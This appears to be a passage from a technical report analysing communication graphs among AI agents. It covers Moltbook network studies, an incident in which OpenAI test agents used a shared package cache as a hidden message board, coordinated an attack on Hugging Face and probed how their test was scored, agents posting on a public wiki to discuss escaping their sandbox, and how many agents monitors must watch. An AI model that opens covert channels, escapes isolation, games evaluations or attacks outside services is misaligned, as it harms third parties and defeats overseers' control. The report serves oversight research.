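The researchers checked *CASPIAN*'s three labels against the benchmarks' attack descriptions and the execution logs. The true origin was the agent that received the malicious instruction, memory entry or tool output. The true amplifier was the agent whose corrupted output was reused by the most other agents, and the true bridge was the first agent after the origin to carry the corruption into another role, group or channel. Across two benchmarks and three frameworks, *CASPIAN* identified the origin in 73–86% of successful attacks, the amplifier in 69–81% and the bridge in 65–73%. It got all three right in 33–51%. These results show how well the labels match an attack's route, but not whether isolating the labelled agents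 would have stopped the attack, because the influence scores come from prediction, without removing an agent or changing a message.

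## Moltbook: the message graph of a social network for agents

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which agents could write to which. Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, left that choice to the agents or the people behind them. Several research groups downloaded its data within weeks and computed the usual graph measures. Most found that a few accounts had a very large share of the links. But the groups defined links so differently that global clustering is 0.043 in one graph and 0.39 in another.

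### The site and its accounts

Moltbook accounts use a programming interface to post in topic communities called submolts, comment on posts, reply to comments and vote. Moltbook grew out of the community around OpenClaw, open-source software for always-on assistants that operate applications on their owners' devices. A harmful instruction in a post could therefore reach an agent able to carry it out.

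Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, but *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found only 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented by 8 February. Of these, 46% had done so exactly once, and the median time between an account's first and last action was 2.48 minutes.

The public record doesn't show how far people steered the accounts. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report on a security hole, found by the firm Wiz, that also implied Moltbook had little or no way to check whether an agent or a person ran an account. Owners also write their agents' prompts, so *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) calls the site a hybrid of humans and AI. Some of the traffic looks like plain scripting. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 34.1% of messages were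 exact duplicates and that seven templates, several of them advertising, made up 16.1% of everything written.

The best-known accounts may not have been independent either. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) list 2,328 of their 11,874 agents under the X account of Moltbook's creator, while no other X account has more than four. They say he created many agents for maintenance and testing. The ten agents whose posts drew the most comments are all listed under his account, so if this listing is accurate, the most prominent authors in the dataset were connected to him.

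### What counts as a link

Holtz drew an edge from each commenter to the agent whose post or comment they answered. Hou and Ji did the same with later data. Price and colleagues had only comments on posts, because their crawl didn't return replies to comments. They also built a second graph, which links two agents if both posted in the same submolt. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses a separate comment graph for each day. MoltGraph's agent-agent graph links all agents that took part in the same burst of activity, which by default means at least five agents commenting or voting on the same item within ten minutes.

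| | Period (2026) | A link means | Agents | Reciprocity | Global clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | comment or reply | 5,981 | 0.197 | 0.043 |
| Hou and Ji | to 2 February | comment or reply | 17,417 | low | above random |
| Price and colleagues, comments | 28 January – 8 February | comment on a post | 14,067 | 0.010 | – |
| Price and colleagues, submolts | 28 January – 8 February | posted in the same submolt | 10,191 | no direction | – |
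| Li, Li and Zhou | 28 January – 8 February | comment or reply, by day | 19 to 23,262 a day | – | – |
| MoltGraph, agent-agent | 28 January – 26 February | active in the same burst | up to 11,874 | no direction | 0.39 |

Two agents can be linked in the shared-submolt graph or the burst graph without either having read anything the other wrote, so neither graph is a message graph. The shared-submolt graph has about 32 million links, 62% of all possible pairs, and almost all of them come from one submolt called "general". If 8,000 agents each post there once, they create 8,000 · 7,999 / 2 ≈ 32 million links.

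The crawls also differ greatly in how many comments they contain. Those by Price and colleagues and by Li, Li and Zhou both end on 8 February, but the first has 192,410 comments and the second has 1,836,711. One reason is that Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post, while *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* reports a post with 20,209. MoltGraph has 101,500 comments from 30 days, fewer than the 115,031 Holtz has from three and a half days.

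Missing comments distort the figures for popular authors most. The agent eudaemon_0 has the highest PageRank in Price and colleagues' comment graph, with comments from 423 different agents. MoltGraph, which covers a longer period, records 895 different commenters on one of eudaemon_0's posts alone.

### Do the agents answer each other?

Reciprocity is the share of directed edges that also have an edge in the opposite direction. Holtz's graph has 70,145 edges between 63,246 pairs of agents, so 6,899 pairs have edges both ways:

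reciprocity = 2 · 6,899 / 70,145 = 0.197

Holtz compares this with 30–70% in some human social networks. Price and colleagues report only 1.0%, and the replies missing from their data probably explain most of the difference from Holtz's figure. Comments in Holtz's data received 0.07 replies on average, or about 8,000 in total. When the author of a post answers a commenter, their one-way link becomes two-way, so 8,000 such answers would be enough to create all 6,899 two-way pairs. Later changes on the site can't be the main reason for the difference, because reciprocity was below 1% in most of Price and colleagues' daily graphs from the first week.

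Whether the site looks like conversations or broadcasts therefore depends on the replies, a small part of the record. Even with them included, it looks mostly like broadcasts, since 93.5% of comments in Holtz's data got no reply.

The typical agent in Holtz's graph received comments from six others and wrote to one. The mean is 11.7 in both directions because a few accounts wrote to very many others. Degree assortativity, the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of a link, is −0.210. Agents with many links tended to be connected to agents with few, as in a star.

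These graphs record comments, so they miss most reading. An agent that reads fifty posts and comments on one has a single link. The number of agents that commented on a harmful post is therefore a lower limit on the number it reached, which could be many times higher.

### Why clustering is 0.043 or 0.39

Even within Holtz's graph, the clustering value depends heavily on how it is calculated. The mean of the agents' individual scores is 0.470, while the global coefficient, based on all triangles in the graph, is 0.043. They differ because the mean counts every agent equally, while the global coefficient counts every pair of neighbours equally, and hubs have most of the pairs.

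Suppose a hub has links to 100 agents, and these 100 also have links among themselves in 50 separate pairs. Each of them has two neighbours (the hub and its partner) that are linked to each other, so it scores 1. The hub scores 0.01, because only 50 of its 4,950 pairs of neighbours are linked. The two kinds of clustering are then

mean of individual scores = (100 · 1 + 0.01) / 101 = 0.99

global = 3 · 50 / (4,950 + 100) = 0.03

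A report that gives only the first number makes this network look tightly knit, although most routes run through one agent.

Holtz's 0.043 and MoltGraph's 0.39 are both global coefficients, so the gap between them has another cause, which is how each method links agents. Bursts in MoltGraph involve about nine agents on average. If nine agents comment on a post, Holtz's method links each of them to the author, which makes nine links and no triangles. MoltGraph's method links the nine to each other, which makes 36 links and 84 triangles. Global clustering is therefore 0 with Holtz's method and 1 with MoltGraph's.

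Agents that take part in several bursts bring the value down from 1. Suppose one agent takes part in 13 bursts of nine, each time with eight new partners. This gives 105 agents and

global clustering = 3 · 13 · 84 / (104 · 28 + 5,356) = 0.40

Each partner has 28 pairs of neighbours, and the repeat participant has 5,356. A value near MoltGraph's can therefore arise without any agent answering another. MoltGraph's other two views have global clustering of 0.45 and 0.49. One of them starts from links between agents and posts. A graph with only such links can't contain triangles, so Mukherjee and colleagues must have converted it into links between agents active on the same post, which would create triangles in the same way.

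Hou and Ji's results on clustering conflict. They compared Moltbook with randomly rewired networks in which every agent keeps its number of links, and found higher clustering in Moltbook but fewer closed triads (triangles). This rewiring hardly changes the number of connected triples, so higher clustering should mean more triangles. The conflict may come from sampling, because Hou and Ji counted triads among 5,000 randomly chosen agents out of 17,417. Such a sample has a 71% chance of leaving out any given hub, along with all its triangles.

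### What the top 1% hold

In MoltGraph's agent-agent graph, the top 1% of agents hold 45.76% of betweenness but only 12.34% of degree. They hold 58.30% of betweenness and 10.01% of degree in the second view, and 65.32% and 8.77% in the third. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign that a very small set of agents occupies the connecting positions.

The 13 bursts produce the same pattern. The repeat participant, one of 105 agents (about 1%), only commented on 13 posts. Yet it has 104 of the 936 link ends, or 11% of all degree, and 100% of the betweenness, because every route between two bursts runs through it. In such a graph, high betweenness mostly shows that an agent was active in groups that otherwise didn't overlap. It doesn't mean that 46% of messages passed through a few agents, and removing those agents would not have stopped any other agent from reading another.

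The same caution applies to Price and colleagues' shared-submolt graph. Four agents are in both the top ten by degree and the top ten by betweenness. The highest betweenness score is twice the second highest and five times the third. An agent can score this high by posting in a combination of submolts that few other agents share.

The comment graphs are better evidence of concentration because their links record messages. The accounts that write the most comments are mostly different from those that receive the most. Price and colleagues scored agents for both roles and found no overlap between the two top-20 lists. Writing is also far more concentrated than receiving. In Li, Li and Zhou's data, three accounts wrote a quarter of all 1.84 million comments, while the three that received the most got 0.6% between them. In simulations by Passaro and colleagues, an agent's share of the conversation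 seemed to matter more than its position. This suggests that the most prolific commenters deserve more attention than those who receive the most comments, although Moltbook doesn't record who read what they wrote.

### Do the same agents stay on top?

Li, Li and Zhou looked for lasting influence by computing PageRank on each day's comment graph. The top ten agents' share of total PageRank fell sharply after the first few days, and the agents that stood out changed from day to day. They conclude that Moltbook has no persistent "supernodes".

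The top ten agents' share fell partly because the network grew. Only 19 agents were active on 28 January, so the top ten were more than half of the network. On 4 February, 23,262 were active, and ten agents were only 0.04% of them. MoltGraph's top 1% includes more agents as the network grows. In Price and colleagues' graph for the whole period, the ten agents with the highest PageRank hold about 2.9% of total PageRank, which is about 40 times what ten average agents would hold.

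The turnover may also look greater than it is because of how Li, Li and Zhou define a supernode. They rank the agents by PageRank, find the largest drop in score between consecutive agents, and call every agent above it a supernode. Suppose the top four scores are 0.030, 0.020, 0.019 and 0.005 on one day and 0.030, 0.018, 0.017 and 0.006 on the next. The largest drop comes after the third agent on the first day and after the first agent on the second. Two of the three supernodes disappear, although no agent has changed rank and the scores have barely moved.

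Still, real turnover is likely, because agents often owed their position to one or two popular posts. In MoltGraph, eudaemon_0 received 3,191 comments on only three posts, and two other agents received more than 1,200 each on a single post. Such agents are central only while their posts are popular. The heavy commenters may not have kept their positions either. About 62% of the comments in Li, Li and Zhou's daily graphs fall on 4 to 6 February, so a few accounts could have written most of their comments in those three days.

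High concentration and high turnover can therefore both be true. MoltGraph merges 30 days into one graph, so an agent can reach its top 1% through a few busy days. The two studies also use different measures, one betweenness among agents active in the same bursts and the other PageRank among agents that comment on each other.

For an operator who wants to watch the most central agents, what matters is how quickly they change. Suppose the top 1% hold 46% of some measure on the day the operator draws up a list, and a fraction q of the listed agents' share carries over from each day to the next. After t days the list covers

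coverage = 46% · qᵗ

until it reaches about 1%, which a random list of the same size would also cover. If q is 0.9, coverage is 22% after a week and 2% after a month. If q is 0.5, the list is useless within a week. Li, Li and Zhou's results suggest that q was well below 1 on Moltbook, at least for authors who received many comments.

A list that the operator updates daily would do better, but not against short campaigns. The bursts in MoltGraph lasted four minutes on average, so yesterday's graph can't show who will take part in today's bursts. An operator could instead use a rule for posts, such as checking any post that draws a certain number of comments within ten minutes, whoever wrote it.

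### How hubs form

Many networks develop hubs through preferential attachment, in which newcomers tend to link to agents that already have many links. In the simplest version, the chance that a new link goes to agent i is

P(i) = k(i) / Σ k(j)

An agent with ten links is then ten times as likely to get the next one as an agent with one link. Small early differences grow, and agents that arrive first have an advantage.

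To look for this advantage in upvotes, Price and colleagues divided agents into four equal groups by the time of their first post. Agents in the earliest group received 1,692 upvotes on average, compared with 33, 16 and 1.9 in the later groups. A few extreme cases inflate the first average, but the earliest group's median is also 21 times the latest group's.

Early agents also had more time to collect votes. If agents had arrived at an even rate and all collected votes equally fast, the earliest group would have had seven times as many votes as the latest, because its members would have been present for seven eighths of the period on average, compared with one eighth for the latest group. This accounts for part of the factor of 21, though arrivals were far from even. Price and colleagues add that early accounts may have had more skilled owners or been promoted by the site, so they call the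 pattern consistent with preferential attachment rather than proof of it.

They suggest three reasons why hubs might form so fast among agents. Language models may have learned from human text to defer to popular accounts. The site displays vote counts and trending posts, which agents can act on within seconds. Models trained to be agreeable may also rarely challenge a popular post. The study can't separate these explanations, but the difference matters to a designer. If the feed shows every agent the same popular posts, hubs will form even among agents that have no preference for popular accounts, and changing the feed would reduce them. If the models favour popular partners, hubs would also form in systems without a feed.

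### Links to outcomes

Most of these studies describe the network without testing whether any measure predicts an outcome. MoltGraph comes closest, comparing posts that drew a burst of activity with other posts from the same submolt and around the same time. Posts with a burst had 506% more engagement in their first five days and appeared 243% more often in snapshots of the site's feeds.

The first result is partly circular, since a post counts as coordinated only if at least five agents engaged with it within ten minutes. The second is more interesting because exposure isn't part of that definition, but a good post could attract both a burst of engagement and a place in the feed, so Mukherjee and colleagues call the results associations rather than effects. They tried six definitions of a burst, and the one used for the main result gives the largest increase in exposure. The other five give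 increases of 102% to 185%. Excluding accounts linked to the running of the site reduces the number of coordinated posts from 5,479 to 2,375 and the rise in exposure from 243% to 105%.

The data on exposure are also limited. The 31 snapshots contain 3,100 entries in total, including repeats. Yet the paper states that 87.23% of the 5,479 coordinated posts, or about 4,800, appeared in at least one snapshot. The total and the percentage can't both be right unless the percentage refers to a much smaller set of posts.

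Even if the association holds, it concerns how many agents gathered at one post, not any agent's centrality or clustering. Greater exposure also isn't necessarily harmful. In the most-commented post in MoltGraph, eudaemon_0 warns about a supply-chain attack through the skill files that agents install. An operator who treated high PageRank as a sign of danger would have investigated eudaemon_0 first.

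Li, Li and Zhou tested whether the links reflect influence. For each comment, they measured whether the commenting agent's later posts were closer in meaning to the post that received the comment than its earlier posts were (using, for example, 20 posts on each side). On average they were not, and the change was about the same when measured against random posts from the same day. This is evidence against treating a comment as a sign of influence, but the test is coarse. It covers only agents that post a lot, and it would miss an agent that followed a harmful instruction once and then went on posting as before.

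MoltGraph seems to show the opposite, that comments often trigger further activity. For example, other agents commented on the same post after 99.75% of one agent's comments in "general". But busy posts attract more comments anyway, and Mukherjee and colleagues don't compare this activity with what would have happened without the agent's comment.

None of the Moltbook studies tests whether clustering is related to harm. In theory, it could reduce or increase harm. Linked neighbours can check an agent's claims with each other, but a false claim can also reach an agent both from its source and through a shared neighbour, so that two agents seem to have confirmed it independently.

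NetSafe's five networks allow a rough check. The mean of the agents' individual clustering scores is 0 in the chain, the ring and the tree, 0.64 in the wheel and 1 in the complete graph. The rank correlation between this mean and accuracy under attack is −0.10 on Fact, −0.30 on CSQA and 0.70 on GSMath. On Fact, the wheel came last and the complete graph second. These two networks, the only ones with any clustering, already led on GSMath without an attacker.

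## The Hugging Face incident: a message graph nobody designed

Moltbook exists for agents to write to each other, but agents have also communicated when they were meant to be isolated. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, and about 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how the agents communicated, mainly from over 70,000 messages and files they sent between 8 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They did the work at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

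They describe who gave work to whom but don't report centrality or clustering scores. The graphs and calculations below are therefore this report's interpretations of their counts, except where the text attributes a result to them.

### Links through a shared resource

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, so the message graph it intended had no links between them. But all the agents installed software from the same package repository, which didn't keep its users' activity separate, so even before any of them tried to communicate, they could see what others were installing. On the evening of 8 July, one agent realised that it could leave text in the names of entries in the repository's cache, and used this to ask for help with its task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files.

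An operator can look for such links before running any agents. This takes two tables, each with a row for every agent and a column for every shared resource. Table W has a 1 where the agent can write to the resource, and table R has a 1 where it can read from it. All other entries are 0. Then

A = W · Rᵀ

gives, for each pair of agents u and v, the number of resources through which u could send something to v. If 20,000 agents can all write to and read from one cache, this gives 20,000 · 19,999 ≈ 400 million possible links in a system designed to have none.

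The calculation is only as accurate as the tables. An engineer who assumes that agents only read packages from the repository would put zeros in the repository's column of W and find no links.

### Five graphs of one board

A message on a shared board has an author but no fixed receiver. The graph that represents the record most directly has two kinds of nodes, agents and posts, with links from each agent to the posts it wrote and from each post to the agents that read it. This graph has no triangles, so its clustering is 0 however closely the agents work together. To compare agents, an analyst has to convert it into a graph of agents only, which the formula above does if W records who wrote each post and R records who read it.

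Suppose A and B each write a post, B reads A's, and C reads both. Linking authors to actual readers gives three links: A to B, A to C and B to C. Linking authors to everyone who *could* read their posts adds a fourth, from B to A. Once C also posts, all six possible links exist, even if nobody reads C's post.

For 1,200 agents that have all posted at least once, the second method gives a complete graph with 1,200 · 1,199 = 1,438,800 directed links. Every agent then scores the same on every centrality measure, so these measures can't identify a coordinator. The method also greatly overstates how much the agents read of each other's posts. By the evening of 9 July, one agent had complained that the list of top-level entries had grown to 14 megabytes, and agents began to set up personal mailboxes so they wouldn't have to search it.

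The table compares this graph with four others.

| A link means | Number of links | What the graph hides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI allowed the two agents to communicate | 0 | All the traffic |
| One agent could read the other's posts | 1,438,800 | Differences between agents |
| An agent used the board, drawn as a node of its own | about 1,200 | Who dealt with whom |
| One agent addressed a message to the other | at most 24,778 by the investigators' count | Posts meant for everyone |
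| One agent gave the other a task | unknown, from probably a few thousand assignments | Agents that acted without an assignment |

Wijk and colleagues classified 63,363 messages as questions, results or shared information, and 24,778 as addressed to or from a particular agent, about 21 for each agent on the board. They used a deliberately strict rule to count addressed messages, and suspect the true number is much higher. The published rule matches only messages that start with one of a few reply markers. It can't match a message that starts with "ask" or "assign", so a graph built with it would leave out many of the messages coordinators used to hand out work.

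On the morning of 11 July, one agent posted that it had reproduced another's method of getting data from Hugging Face, and hundreds of agents soon left their earlier projects to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours took part. A language model sorted the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the motives of only 25 included an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail, but if the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because of what they had read. A graph of task assignments would also leave out the links that explain why those agents joined.

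Weighting the links by the number of entries would be misleading, because most entries were pieces of files. The board held about 1.2 million entries that followed the agents' convention for messages, and 87% of them were fragments of 5,855 files. The average file took up about 180 entries, so an agent that shared one would look as busy as an agent that wrote 180 messages.

A better weight would be how much a post changed what its readers did. Wijk and colleagues had a language model pick out the most important posts that each agent read and score each one from 1 to 5 by how far the reader changed course. They report that traffic weighted by the square of this score is highly concentrated. These scores come closer to measuring influence than any count of messages, but they are a model's judgement. Nobody used Zhu's method from *SwarmSafe-Delta* and reran an agent without the post to see what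 it would have done.

### A coordinator's share and its reach

About ten hours after the board's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark OpenAI's redaction). The founder sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE[big] began to hand out work. It had made 31 assignments by 13:00 on 9 July and went on to make hundreds.

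Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Its share fell from a peak near 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators became more active. The structure therefore seems looser than the "sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

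Its reach was wider than these percentages suggest, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 runs that the investigators sampled at random, 9 (30%) had received an assignment that led back to PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 48%. If the sample represents all 1,200 agents on the board, between about 200 and 575 of them did work that started with PHASEONE[big].

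(A caption in the web version of Wijk and colleagues' report describes the 30 as "randomly selected downstream agents". If all 30 had been downstream of PHASEONE[big], the figure of 9 would make no sense, so the caption is probably wrong.)

Out-degree counts only an agent's direct contacts. If a coordinator gives work to a agents and each of them passes some on to b others, all different, then

out-degree = a

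agents reached = a · (1 + b)

With a = 5 and b = 4, the coordinator has an out-degree of 5 and reaches 25 agents. The incident includes a chain like this. PHASEONE[big] put three agents, one after another, in charge of a project to learn how the test was scored, and told them to recruit volunteers. The volunteer that finally obtained a result was apparently two steps from PHASEONE[big], and it had help from at least half a dozen other agents.

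The difference between 10% and 30% does not measure this delegation, though, because the first is a share of assignments and the second a share of agents. An agent that receives several assignments has several chances of getting one from PHASEONE[big]. If 10% of assignments come from PHASEONE[big] and they are spread at random, the chance that an agent with k assignments has at least one of them is

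P = 1 − 0.9ᵏ

If each assignment has a 10% chance of being PHASEONE[big], an agent has a 27% chance of getting it at least once in three assignments and a 34% chance in four. There were hundreds of PHASEONE[big] assignments, and they made up about 10% of the total, which implies a few thousand assignments overall, or a few for each agent. PHASEONE[big] could therefore have reached around 30% of the agents without any delegation. Delegation did happen and must have added to its reach, but these percentages don't show how much.

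PHASEONE[big] was also not a single point of failure. In the sample, 21 of the 30 agents had received no work that led back to it, and every agent could still read the board without it. It sent some assignments once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, but it was not one of the main coordinators. An operator who ranked the agents by assignments on 9 July and watched only the top one would have been watching a minor participant two days later.

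The search for a way into Hugging Face seems to have started with the board's founder, which asked on the morning of 9 July whether anyone had login credentials. The agent that found some took up the task about 26 hours later, probably on a third agent's instructions. Posts stay on the board, so they can have effects long after their authors have moved on to other work. Separate graphs for each day would put this request in one graph and the response in the next.

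### After the coordinators stopped

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that a language model had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had also stopped. Activity related to Hugging Face then fell sharply.

The slowdown after the hubs stopped is not a clean test of what removing hubs does, because many other agents stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended together, though they suspect that an outside process killed them. They also attribute the slowdown partly to the attack's failure to produce anything useful about the scoring. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

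A loss of ordinary agents can reduce traffic a great deal by itself. Suppose 500 agents send 1,000 messages an hour and 300 of them stop. If the other 200 keep writing at their old rate, traffic falls to 400 messages. But much of the traffic on the board consisted of questions and replies, so agents may write less when there are fewer others to answer. If traffic is proportional to the number of pairs of active agents, it falls to

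1,000 · (200 · 199) / (500 · 499) ≈ 160

That is an 84% drop with no coordinators involved, so a drop of this size after the coordinators stopped would not show that the others depended on them.

The agents that kept running could provide a better test. If the coordinators mattered, agents that had been taking work from them should have slowed down more than agents that had not. The coordinators may have picked the most capable agents, so an analyst would have to compare agents with similar tasks and budgets. The experiments that moved an attacker between the hub and a leaf of a star avoided this problem because the researchers could keep everything else the same.

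The history of the board suggests that the agents could replace a coordinator quickly. The founder handed over to PHASEONE[big] on 9 July, and other agents had taken the lead by 11 July, well before the mass exit. On 13 July, the agent CDA23 was coordinating a new effort against OpenAI's own package repository and probably also what was left of the attack on Hugging Face. The eleven coordinators that stopped on 12 July may have had very high out-degrees, but another agent was organising some of their work within about a day.

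If the board is drawn as a node, it is the graph's only articulation point, since removing it cuts every link. On 6 July, after agents overloaded the repository, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased an earlier board and the messages on it. The first runs in the investigators' data began around 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day agents were exchanging messages again. Deleting the earlier board had not removed the shared resource that made the links possible.

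The main board also outlasted many of its users. Wijk and colleagues found that a later group of agents rediscovered it after 13 July and copied a message-signing method from the earlier group. Removing an agent from a chat between running agents ends its influence except through those it has already convinced, but its posts on a board can still influence agents that start after it has stopped.

### Names, times and missing messages

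A graph of this record depends on knowing which agent wrote what. During their first two visits to OpenAI, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" named a phase in a large project. They learned only on the third visit that it usually meant a particular agent. An analyst who made the same mistake would leave out one of the most important nodes in the graph. An analyst who realized the name referred to an agent but merged PHASEONE[big] with the founder, PHASEONE10841, would create a hub with the links of both.

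Agents could also post under any name they liked. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. CDA23 then published a cryptographic key so that others could check which messages really came from it. By the end of the day, 19 agents had done the same and sent 429 signed messages, 90 of them from CDA23. Signed messages made up less than 1% of the traffic, so the investigators had to match the rest with the transcripts of individual runs. In a random sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and found a likely author for nearly all of the others.

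This worked only because OpenAI eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. A link can be included in a graph only if both of its ends are in the data, so missing data damage a graph more than a simple count. If the 285 had been a random sample from 1,200 agents, they would have included both ends of only (285/1,200)² ≈ 6% of links. But the sample wasn't random, because OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the attack.

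The order of events is uncertain in places. The transcripts gave times only for the start and end of each run, so the investigators estimated when each action happened from moments at which an agent had checked the clock. When they tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. But the known times tend to cluster, so the test is a poor guide to long stretches without any, where the estimates may be off by hours. The order matters for deciding which agent influenced which. One agent set up a mailbox on the evening of 9 July, and another did so about five hours later. Wijk and colleagues believe the second had the idea independently, so the graph should have no link between them.

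Language models did most of the analysis, and their errors may be systematic. The main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that it made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. It also chose the eleven coordinators. The share of assignments that PHASEONE[big] sent is uncertain too, because its numerator and denominator come from different ways of recognising an assignment.

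Finally, some messages were on other boards, including one that agents had started in the same repository about five hours before the main board. The main board's founder didn't know about it. OpenAI estimates that the main board has at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the repository. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services. The missing few percent of messages would hardly change the agents' average degree, but they could change which agents look like articulation points, because a single missing link may be the only other route between two groups.

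### The German wiki

Agents that appear to be OpenAI's had used a public website in much the same way a few weeks earlier. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), they posted about 18,000 messages under some 3,700 self-chosen names on DseWiki, a German programming wiki. Fortune (2026) credits the discovery to independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective. The dataset these researchers published is somewhat smaller, with 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages under 3,103 names from 11 May to 2 July, according to TechSpot.

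As a two-part graph, this dataset has 3,103 + 4,584 = 7,687 nodes and at most 14,666 links, since several edits to a page under the same name make only one link. There are about 4.7 edits per name, compared with 53 messages per agent on the board at OpenAI. Some of this difference may come from the names, because an agent that comes back under a new name counts as two nodes, with its links split between them. The opposite error is also possible. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and several agents could easily have chosen the same one, which would make them look like a single hub.

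A wiki's history records who edited a page but not who read it. The Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan reports that some agents returned to what others had written and used it in their own tasks, so at least some messages had an effect. But linking all the agents that edited the same page would have the same problem as the Moltbook graphs that linked agents active on the same post. It would also leave out agents that only read the page.

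The timing of the edits also makes a single graph of the whole period misleading. In his blog summary of the researchers' report, Willison writes that agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and that activity dropped to zero on 22 June. Nearly nine tenths of the edits in the dataset therefore probably come from that week, so a measure computed for all seven weeks mostly reflects that week.

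A human moderator had begun to delete the agents' pages. By 19 June, agents had noticed that the pages were being deleted in alphabetical order and had started to make backup copies with names beginning in "ZZZ". A page that many agents rely on is a possible single point of failure, and a copy gives them a second route, as the new link between B and F did for the two teams in the seven-agent example. Here, though, the agents added the route themselves in response to the deletions, whereas a measure of how much damage losing a node would do to a graph assumes that the other nodes don't react.

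The wiki was probably not the only such site. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had identified 12 more websites that agents had used without authorisation. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher who searched for the agents' unusual names and repeated phrases, told Axios (*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026) that the wiki "could be like one island". If some agents posted on more than one of these sites, groups that look separate in each site's graph were connected, and reachability computed from a single board is only a lower limit.

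## How many agents must be watched to see the messages that matter

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked from a record of almost everything the agents had written. Reading that much while a system runs is expensive, so an operator may be able to watch only some of the agents. To watch an agent here means that a person or program outside it reads everything it sends and receives. The oversight reach of a set S of watched agents is

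reach(S) = (messages with a sender or receiver in S) / (all messages)

If only the graph is available and not the message counts, links take the place of messages.

### Two kinds of coverage

A group of agents is a dominating set if every agent outside it is linked to at least one member. In the seven-agent graph, C and E form one, because A, B and D are neighbours of C, and F and G are neighbours of E. A single agent would need six neighbours to form one, and no agent has more than three.

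A vertex cover is a group of agents that includes at least one end of every link. The smallest one here has four agents. A, B and C are all linked to each other, so if only one of them were watched, the other two could write to each other unseen. The same is true of E, F and G. A cover therefore needs at least two agents from each team, and A, C, E and F are enough.

| Watched agents | Links seen | Dominating set | Vertex cover |
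|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 of 8 | no | no |
| C | 3 of 8 | no | no |
| C, E | 6 of 8 | yes | no |
| A, C, E, F | 8 of 8 | yes | yes |

The kind of coverage an operator needs depends on the threat. Watching a dominating set is enough to catch an agent that sends the same false claim to all its neighbours, because either that agent or at least one of its neighbours is watched. It can miss two agents that plan something privately, as A and B could if only C and E were watched.

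D has the highest betweenness in the graph but sees fewer links than any other agent in the table. It is still a good place to watch messages between the teams. A monitor at D sees nothing that happens within a team, but it sees each report both as D receives it and as D sends it on, so it would notice if D altered one.

Weighting links by message count can change which agents have the greatest reach. Suppose A and B exchange 200 messages and every other link carries 10, for a total of 270. C and E together then have a reach of 60/270, or 22%, while A alone has 210/270, or 78%. The most important message may still be one of the 60 that A neither sends nor receives. If an operator can estimate how much harm each link could do, as MESA tries to, those estimates can replace the message counts in the formula.

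The number of agents to watch also depends heavily on the topology. These are the smallest sets for six agents.

| | Links | Dominating set | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Chain | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Wheel | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Complete | 15 | 1 | 5 |

With 100 agents, watching one agent is still enough to see every message in a star, while a complete graph requires watching 99. The star therefore requires the least monitoring, but an attacker at its hub did the most damage in the experiments by Abedini and colleagues. Watching only the hub works if the monitor reads its messages directly rather than relying on the hub's reports, which a compromised hub could falsify.

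Partial coverage costs less than these numbers suggest. A link goes unseen only if neither end is watched, so if an operator watches a random fraction f of a large group,

reach ≈ 1 − (1 − f)²

Watching a fifth of the agents covers 36% of the links, half covers 75% and 70% covers 91%.

No known fast method always finds the smallest vertex cover of a large graph, but a simple method finds one at most twice that size. It picks any link with no watched end, adds both its agents to the watch list, and repeats until no such link is left. The picked links share no agents, so any cover must include a different agent for each one, and this method includes two. In the seven-agent graph, it might pick AB, CD and EF and watch six agents when four would be enough.

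All these calculations assume that the graph includes every channel. OpenAI intended its test agents to have no links between them, so by these calculations monitors would not have needed to watch any of them.

### Agents that choose their own monitors

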